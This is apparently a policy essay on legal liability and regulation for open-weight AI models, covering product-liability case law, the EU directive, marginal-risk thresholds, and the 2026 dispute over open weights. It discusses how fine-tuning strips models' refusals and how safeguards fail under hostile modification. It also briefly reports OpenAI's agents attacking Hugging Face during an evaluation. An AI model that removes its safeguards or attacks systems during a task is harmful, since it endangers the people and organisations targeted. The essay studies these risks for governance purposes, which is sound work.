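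A warning would not stop the hospital's attacker, who removed the refusals on purpose, but it could help a company that fine-tunes a model in good faith. A useful warning might read: "After fine-tuning on ordinary customer-service data, this model answered 40% of harmful requests, up from 3%. Test it again before you deploy it, and use the filter we publish with it." These numbers are invented, and a developer can't supply real ones unless it has tested modified versions of its own model. The duty to warn is therefore a fairly strong legal argument for testing after harmless fine-tuning, but a weak one for testing after hostile fine-tuning.

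The Second Circuit also eased the plaintiff's burden of proving causation. If a failure is careless because it tends to cause a certain kind of injury, and that injury happens, the defendant has to produce evidence that the failure made no difference. If a court extended this reasoning to testing, a developer that hadn't tested its model would need evidence that testing wouldn't have prevented the harm. It might, for example, show that a rival model could have done the same damage.

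Other judges have read these decisions narrowly. In *Scardefield v Telsmith Inc* (1999), New York's Appellate Division refused to apply the *Liriano* ruling to a different machine, emphasizing that Hobart had known its customers routinely removed the guards. Developers of open-weight models would struggle to use that distinction, because they know that users routinely remove safeguards. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a later suit over another unguarded grinder. The worker's design claim failed under the *Robinson* rule because nothing showed that the grinder was meant to be used without its guard. His warning claim also failed because, although he said he had never seen a warning label, nothing showed that a missing warning had caused the injury.

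### New Jersey's different answer

New Jersey judges give more weight to foreseeability. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), a worker hurt his hand in a die-casting machine, which presses molten metal into shape. The manufacturer had sold the machine without a safety gate, and an operator had to push a button to start each cycle. The worker's employer added a gate and a trip wire that restarted the machine whenever a finished piece fell on the wire.

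The court sent the case to trial, ruling that a manufacturer can be liable for an altered product if the alteration "was foreseeable and could have been prevented or reduced by the manufacturer." Under the New Jersey Courts' standard jury instructions, foreseeability is an objective test based on general experience in the industry, so a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that it hadn't thought about fine-tuning.

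The decision doesn't simply reverse the New York rule, because Soler's expert said the machine was defective from the start for lack of a gate, while Robinson's machine had a gate that worked. Among open models, the closest match to Soler's machine would be one released with weak safeguards or none, which someone else then trained to be more dangerous. Even then, a claimant would have to show that the developer could have prevented or reduced the danger.

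### What would a safer design be?

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which judges often follow but don't have to. Under its second Restatement of torts, from 1965, a seller is strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold." The New Jersey Supreme Court quoted another court's view that only unexpected changes should excuse the seller, because the full rule refers to the condition in which the seller expects the product to arrive.

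Under the third Restatement, from 1998, people who claim that a design is defective have more to prove. They must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. According to the Institute's commentary, that judgment takes foreseeable modification into account, but sellers have no duty to design around some user behavior because it is so unreasonable and so costly to guard against. Some states don't require proof of an alternative design.

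For open weights, a claimant could propose several alternatives:

| Alternative | What it might reduce | How the developer would reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals hardened against fine-tuning | Removal by attackers and by accident | Published versions fail under persistent attack or make the model much less useful |
| Pretraining data filtering | Help with narrow subjects such as virology | Someone with the right data can restore the knowledge cheaply |
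| Hazardous knowledge confined to a part that the developer withholds | The same subjects | The method is too new, and has the same weakness |
| Hosting the model | Most modification by outsiders | It is a different product |

Pretraining data filtering is the strongest candidate, because it is cheap and has withstood far more fine-tuning than the defenses developers add afterward. A claimant injured by a biological attack could reasonably ask why a developer left it out. The family in the hospital example would have a much weaker argument, because nobody has shown that filtering keeps a capable coding model from hacking.

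Hosting the model instead of releasing its weights would reduce risk the most, but a court might not accept it as an alternative design. A motorcyclist who breaks a leg can't usually argue that the maker should have built a car. Similarly, people choose open weights so they can run and alter the model themselves, which hosting would prevent. Under the Institute's commentary, a plaintiff doesn't have to show an alternative design if a product is dangerous enough and has little enough value, but this exception is meant for extreme cases. A general-purpose model that hospitals and universities use would be unlikely to qualify.

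In a product-liability case, failing to test matters only if the test would have led to a safer design or a better warning. Because a test is not itself a design, a claimant under the third Restatement has a stronger argument that the developer should have filtered the data than that it should have run the test. The test would still be good evidence of whether filtering would have made a difference.

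Another open question is whether a file of weights is a "product." In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, but those claims concerned a chatbot app that the company ran for its users, not weights that anyone could download.

### When the person who does the harm is a criminal

In the hospital case, unlike the factory cases, the last person in the chain committed a crime. Defendants often argue that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the connection between their own conduct and the harm.

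The New York Court of Appeals considered a version of this question in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers, arguing that careless marketing and distribution had fed the illegal market. The court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care in marketing and distributing the guns, because the chain from maker to distributor to dealer to criminal was long, the manufacturers couldn't control the criminals, and the number of possible claimants was enormous. It also said that foreseeability alone doesn't create a duty. The court rejected a comparison with handing a loaded gun to a child because the relatives hadn't shown that the makers knew which dealers were supplying criminals.

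An open-weight developer would use almost every part of this reasoning. It knows that some people who download its model will misuse it, but not which ones. Together, New York's decisions on modification and on crime would make the hospital case very hard to win there.

The family could reply that the developer controlled the decisive step, because it chose whether to publish the weights and in what form. A gun maker, by contrast, sells through dealers it might not be able to supervise. The second Restatement also helps the family. Under one of its rules, if a defendant is careless because someone is likely to act in a certain way, that person's act doesn't free the defendant from liability, even if the act is a crime. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk can still be liable if a burglar uses them. Some courts outside New York had also allowed suits against gun makers to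 proceed before Congress blocked most of them in 2005. Congress has given AI developers no comparable protection.

Scholars disagree about what the rule should be. Weil would go further than negligence and hold developers strictly liable for harms from advanced AI that they can't reliably predict or control, treating AI development like other abnormally dangerous activities. Under that rule, a developer couldn't escape liability by showing that it tested carefully. In the 2024 RAND guide *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that existing law already exposes developers to substantial liability, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. They thought courts in different states might treat third-party misuse very differently.

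Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues warned in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024) that liability for downstream harm would burden open developers most, because they can't control or monitor how people use their models. A company that hosts its model can reduce its legal risk by monitoring users, but an open developer can do so mainly by weakening the model or not publishing it.

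Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different rules. The worry about lack of control is strongest against strict liability, because the developer would pay however careful it was. It is weaker against a duty to test, because the developer fully controls the model during testing. California's vetoed SB 1047 took the narrower approach. It would have required developers by statute to take reasonable care, including for derivatives of their models, which would have settled part of the argument about duty without making developers guarantee the outcome.

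### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so it won't cover models released earlier. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but doesn't expressly settle whether a file of weights on its own qualifies. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, with no cap on the total.

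The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. A university that posts a small model for other researchers would normally be exempt. A company that gives away its weights to win customers for a paid service probably wouldn't be, though courts will have to decide which companies qualify. Thinking Machines, for instance, publishes Inkling for free and sells fine-tuning for it. If a medical software company builds the university's exempt model into its product, the company is liable for defects in that product, and the university isn't.

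Several provisions affect modified models:

- A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes its manufacturer for the purposes of liability.
- If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink.
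- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

In the hospital case, the third point means that the hacker's crime wouldn't by itself excuse the developer. The family would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. Courts may well decide that nobody is entitled to expect a model to stay safe after a criminal has retrained it. Patients have a better argument if ordinary fine-tuning made the model dangerous, because the developer advertised it for fine-tuning.

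The disclosure rule could affect testing most, because a developer that ran a worst-case test might have to hand over a damaging result. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing, unless a regulator requires the test or courts treat not testing as evidence against the company.

### Could small developers meet the standard?

Negligence law generally doesn't excuse a company because it is short of money. A small trucking firm needs working brakes as much as a large one does. Under the Hand formula, however, a weak model justifies less testing, whoever built it, because it has a smaller chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

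Almost any developer can afford to remove a model's refusals and test it again. At $5 per chip-hour, a server with eight high-end chips costs $960 a day. Staff time might bring the total to roughly the $20,000 in the hypothetical table. That is worth spending to avert even a 1-in-a-million chance of a $50 billion harm, which is an expected loss of $50,000. A developer that can afford to train a reasonably capable model would find it hard to justify skipping this step.

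A full test costing $2 million would take a fifth of a start-up's $10 million budget. The start-up may also lack people who can judge a model's advice on growing a virus, and it can't easily obtain the private tests and specialist data that OpenAI used. If its model is well below the frontier, it could reasonably rely on published results for a stronger model. If a more capable model trained on similar data remains harmless after hostile fine-tuning, a weaker one probably will too, but a court would want evidence that the two are comparable.

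A small company with a model near the frontier cannot take this shortcut, and its size does not lower the standard under the formula. It could ask a government institute to test the model, share the cost with other developers, or host the model until it can pay for the testing.

An unclear standard is also a greater risk to small developers than an expensive one. In a negligence case, a jury decides what care was reasonable only after the harm has happened. OpenAI can hire lawyers to predict what a jury will think and can absorb the cost if they are wrong. A start-up would be better off with a published rule that names the test, the level of capability that triggers it and the results that satisfy it.

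## Does the duty in effect forbid open weights?

A published rule would have to specify a test result that would block a release. Critics expect any such rule to end open-weight releases, because no developer can prevent other people from removing a model's safeguards.

### From removable safeguards to a ceiling on capability

Their argument has four steps:

1. A developer may publish a model's weights only if the model would still be tolerable after hostile modification.
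2. No known safeguard reliably survives hostile modification.
3. A safeguard therefore can't make an otherwise intolerable model fit to publish.
4. So whether a developer may publish depends on what the model can do without its safeguards.

The steps hold, but filtering pretraining data makes hazardous knowledge slower and somewhat more expensive to restore, so step 4 depends on what an attacker could get out of the model on a plausible budget.

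But the argument stops short of a ban. To reach one, critics need a further premise, that every model worth publishing would be intolerable without its safeguards. That isn't true of a small model that translates documents, since a criminal who strips its refusals gets a rude translator. The critics' conclusion follows only from a different rule, which requires the safeguards themselves to survive:

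| Model | If the safeguards must survive | If the modified model must be tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Small translation model | No release | Release |
| General assistant well behind the best models | No release | Release, after a test |
| Model that can break into well-defended networks | No release | No release |

A strict reading of the EU's Code of Practice would produce the middle column, so the wording of these rules matters. Under the right-hand column, the duty limits capability. OpenAI and Thinking Machines each ran a worst-case fine-tuning test and then published their weights, so developers can do both, at least when they judge the results themselves.

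The ceiling still restricts the strongest open models. A company that plans to publish a model as good as the best hosted ones might reasonably call it a ban. If the ceiling stays fixed while models improve, it will also exclude more of them each year. The dispute is therefore about how much capability is too much, and what a regulator should compare a model with.

### Dangerous compared with what?

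Most developers answer by estimating marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for doing this and worked through two examples:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do it | Hackers, small groups, states | Individuals targeting people they know or public figures |
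| Risk without open models | Free tools already automate much of the search | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting bugs | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| Risk that open models add | No evidence of successful use by attackers | Considerable, since a non-expert can use a model tuned to one person |
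| Ease of new defenses | Models also help defenders find flaws | Poor, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to good tools | Models already released will stay in use |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. It judged this risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for making non-consensual intimate images. The test can therefore count against open models, which critics of marginal risk sometimes forget. The evidence against open models is also thin, since six of the seven earlier misuse studies the paper examined left out or only partly covered some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk.

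The verdict on software flaws dates from February 2024. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries. This doesn't prove that the model found new flaws for them, but it makes it much harder to claim that there is "no evidence of successful use."

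Official judgments from that year have also become dated. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the July 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, described the added cyber risk as unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It also stated that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet, but warned that future models might be different. A year later, OpenAI began treating one of its own products as High in biology. A finding of low marginal risk therefore applies only to the models it covers.

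The absolute size of an increase in risk matters as well as the percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper on how companies should set limits, recommends using marginal risk for harms that exist without AI, but with the increase stated in absolute terms. It gives the example of heart attacks and shark attacks. If heart attacks kill a million people a year, a 5% increase means 50,000 more deaths a year, while if shark attacks kill ten, it means one more death every two years.

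Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their method "is not a complete framework for making release decisions." It doesn't weigh the added risk against the added benefit or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model private. A company that publishes a model whenever marginal risk is low, and withholds it whenever marginal risk is high, is using the method in a way its creators warned against.

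### How small additions compound

Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the harm people can do with freely available tools. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases would increase the harm by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and fifteen would more than double it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that accumulating small risks in this way could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for developers to judge each open release against the one before.

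Open models' scores on ExploitBench show how this could happen. GLM-5.2 scored about 24, and UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32. Z.AI then reported 54 for GLM-5.3. Z.AI and Moonshot published the weights of all three within about ten weeks. Under a rule that let a release raise the best open score by no more than 15 points, Kimi K3 would pass and GLM-5.3, which added 22, would fail. But if another company had published a model scoring 43 in between, GLM-5.3 would have added only 11 points and passed, even though the public would have received the same model.

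The compounding calculation assumes that each release is better than everything already available and that defenses don't improve. Most releases don't meet the first condition, and a hundred mediocre models published after a strong one may add almost no harm. If each release raises harm by 5% and defenders then cut it by 5%, the total after ten rounds is (1.05 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98, slightly below where it began. Whether small increases add up therefore depends on how fast defenders can respond, which differs from one field to another.

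One way to stop the drift is to compare every new model with the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which one they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge acceptability against a stable baseline. Comparing each new model with the last can lead to what *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks."

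A fixed baseline also has an awkward result, because it can treat equal increases differently. If a regulator allows a total increase of 50% over the 2023 level, the eighth release in the example brings the total to 48% and passes. The ninth brings it to 55% and fails, although it adds the same 5% as the others. Its developer can fairly object that withholding the model won't remove the first eight from anyone's computer. The regulator can answer that a fishing quota treats the last boat the same way, and that without a limit further releases would keep raising the total.

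### Waiting for someone else to go first

A marginal-risk rule also gives developers a reason to wait for a less careful company to publish first. Suppose three companies each have an unreleased model that scores 50 on a hacking test. The best open model scores 40, and the rule lets a release raise that score by at most 5 points, so none of the three may publish. If a fourth company ignores the rule and publishes a model scoring 50, the other three can publish theirs, because they no longer raise the best open score.

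Some company policies already work this way. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research institute GovAI, several developers' policies let them lower their safeguards once a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general. The reasoning is also hard to fault for any one company, since withholding a model that adds no risk doesn't make anyone safer.

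The collective result can still be bad. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that companies will count models they only expect competitors to release, so that each acts recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. A regulator could prevent this by counting only models that people can already download. It should also be careful about counting hosted models. For example, Anthropic has made Mythos Preview available only to selected organizations for defensive work, so a company that published an equally capable open model could not claim that the public already had those capabilities.

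None of this stops a company outside the regulator's reach from releasing a strong model first. If a Chinese developer does so, a marginal-risk rule in the United States immediately becomes looser, while a fixed ceiling keeps American developers from publishing something foreign developers already offer. Most of the political argument since the summer of 2026 has been about this problem.

### What the critics are defending

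Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off the current dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's strong performance and low price alarmed Silicon Valley, and that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. On July 24, technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CBS News reported more than 70 signatories, and a later copy lists well over 200. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though they mostly sell hosted models.

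The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They object to prohibition, and to "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or drive innovation overseas. They also say openness makes testing and red-teaming easier. A company could sign the letter and still support a worst-case fine-tuning test. Supporting a decision to withhold a model based on test results would be harder, because the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms," and a test before release can only predict harm.

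The signatories' economic case is strong, and most of it doesn't depend on dangerous models. Start-ups, universities and hospitals can build on an open model without training one or relying on a single supplier. Hosting companies compete to serve the same weights, which pushes prices down. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), a long run of its hacking simulations cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. But the signatories recommend keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialized ones for everything else. A ceiling that barred only models able to attack well-defended networks would leave most of that everyday use unaffected.

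Kapoor and colleagues also expected the effect on competition to be limited: open models would increase it among companies that build on them, but not in the concentrated markets for computing and chips. Nvidia and Microsoft, two of the letter's most prominent signatories, sell the computing that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Both sides therefore have a commercial interest, which doesn't settle the argument either way.

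Outside scientists need a model's weights to study how it works inside, to repeat one another's experiments, and to run studies that a hosted model's filters would block. In every tamper-resistance experiment described earlier, the researchers had the weights of the models they used. Much of this work can use older or smaller models, but some dangers may appear only in the most capable ones.

Defense against hacking is the one argument that requires strong open models in a dangerous field. The letter's signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They could point to Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in, when the safeguards of hosted models blocked its work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events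 in hours rather than the usual days. The analysis sent no stolen passwords or attack data outside the company's systems.

Three days after the letter, Nvidia announced an alliance to build open security tools and cited the incident as proof that defenders need open frontier models. Nvidia argues in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that blanket restrictions would weaken defense and leave security dependent on a few closed providers.

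The incident shows clearly that a defender may need a capable model it controls, but it is weaker evidence against a ceiling. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack logs. That takes less ability than writing new attacks on a well-defended browser, so a rule might allow models that can do only the first. Hosts could also approve known security teams in advance. Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

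Other critics think the debate focuses on the wrong risk. A programmer who blogs as antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab while it tests a new model. OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack during an evaluation, which supports his prediction. But lab accidents are a separate problem from dangerous open-weight releases, and a regulator can act on both.

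### Why supporters want the test before release

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He also thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing for security, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

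Amodei instead wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). He thinks that whether an open model is riskier, and whether its developer can reduce the risk, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance." He doesn't say what result would block a release. Without a threshold, the company still decides whether to release the model, but a strict threshold revives the critics' worry that the duty would in effect forbid open weights.

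His main disagreement with the letter is about who gains from wide access. In hacking, a defender who finds a flaw first can often repair it with a software update. Amodei fears that in biology, by contrast, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. In the compounding example, defenders in this field can't take back 5% after each release.

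AISI emphasizes that release is irreversible, so a developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the public $100 million in lost benefits and a mistaken release would cause a $50 billion loss. The delay is worthwhile if what the developer learns lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 0.2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier cost-benefit calculation. Critics would add that delay can also do lasting damage, since customers who adopt a competitor's model may never come back.

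Many people who work on the safety of open models belong to neither camp. EleutherAI, whose researchers helped show how long the effects of filtering pretraining data can last, signed the letter. Thinking Machines joined Nvidia's alliance but wrote four days later that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward." AISI uses open weights in its safety research and recommends combining several partial measures, since no current approach guarantees safety.

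Amodei concedes the critics' best point, that testing would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. Without global testing, a duty in one country still stops its developers from being the first to publish something dangerous, which matters a lot if they lead the field and less otherwise.

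In October 2026 China's government proposed restricting its own developers by adding advanced AI to its list of controlled exports, rather than through a testing duty. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers models trained with 10²⁶ operations, models with two trillion parameters or more, and models ranked in the world's top ten. The restrictions would not cover access through an API or a website, so they would fall mainly on published weights. According to Ding and Anderson, the government also proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If China adopts these rules, American critics will find it harder to argue that restraint in the United States simply lets China take the lead.

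### How soon would the line bind?

The answer depends largely on where a regulator draws the line, and the best evidence is on hacking. AISI compared open models with hosted models that had performed about as well on its tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hosted models four months earlier. On simulated network attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI puts the gap between open and hosted models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

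One possible threshold is the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI applied when it decided to publish gpt-oss. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026). Since GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks, a threshold at High might already exclude the best open models. The comparison is rough because AISI and OpenAI use different tasks, and a retrained GLM-5.2 would probably score higher.

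A more permissive regulator might choose the framework's top level, Critical. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, as its first at that level in cybersecurity. The last two columns below simply add AISI's gap to the date of each hosted model. They are extrapolations, not forecasts by AISI or anyone else:

| Hosted model | Date | Open equivalent after 4 months | After 7 months |
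|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, designated Critical | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

AISI gives a good reason to distrust the lower rows. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. Later, in August, GLM-5.3 matched newer hosted models at finding known flaws but was far behind them at turning flaws into working attacks. An open model could match Astra on some tests early in 2027 and still fall well short of the Critical level.

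Developers may also choose to widen the gap. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. These decisions and China's draft export controls suggest that the strongest open models of 2027 may be worse at hacking than the trend implies.

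AISI's figures don't cover biology, where no comparable estimate exists. In hacking, a threshold at either level would allow most open models, including nearly all of those small enough to run on a laptop, but would exclude the few that compete with the best hosted models. Ordinary programmers also benefit from models that are good at finding bugs, so a hacking threshold could keep the best general coding models closed too.

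### Staged release, gated weights and weaker versions

A developer whose model exceeds the risk threshold doesn't have to withhold it entirely. It could release the model in stages, starting with defenders. Thinking Machines points out that defenders need to work with a capable model to build defenses, but each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse it. The company adds that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

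If another developer is likely to publish an equally strong model in four to seven months, as AISI's gap suggests, a stage that lasts a year protects people for only part of that time. A stage of two weeks, roughly what Z.AI allowed for GLM-5.3, lets defenders patch only the most urgent flaws. Staging works much better against hacking than against biological weapons, since a few months is enough to repair a lot of software but not to develop a vaccine. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to hold its model until defenses outside software had improved.

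A second option is gated weights, where the developer sends the weights to approved researchers and companies and forbids them to share the files. Meta tried something like this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that restrictions on who may use a model are difficult to enforce. The difficulty grows with the number of copies. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, ten holders have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and two hundred have an 87% chance. Gating can therefore work for a handful of well-secured laboratories, but it isn't a substitute for open release. A developer could also let researchers study the weights on the developer's computers, which avoids distributing copies but wouldn't have helped Hugging Face keep its attack data on its own systems.

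The developer can also publish a weaker or filtered version and host the full one. This keeps most of the economic benefit, but only works if the published version actually lacks the dangerous ability. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect." NTIA quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's warning about Evo, a model for biological design. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability "is far from final" once the weights are public.

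Confining the hazardous knowledge to a removable module could make such a version safer. Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on this, and Amodei calls the research promising. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a model as large as the strongest open ones.

Versions that are simply weaker are easier to trust, but they have to be good enough for people to want them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the government give the leading American labs the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The think tank, which favors competition in AI, accepts that these versions must be strong enough to beat Chinese models and safe enough to publish, and that the range between the two may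 be narrow.

AISI's estimates suggest that the window for a competitive release is narrow. If the best Chinese open models are about four to seven months behind the hosted frontier in hacking, and the gap is similar for ordinary work, they would usually outperform a lab's year-old model. To compete, the lab would have to publish a model only a few months old, whose dangers outsiders had barely begun to explore. The independent evaluators would need to retrain each version for harm themselves, because a lab that must publish on schedule has an incentive to test its own model lightly.
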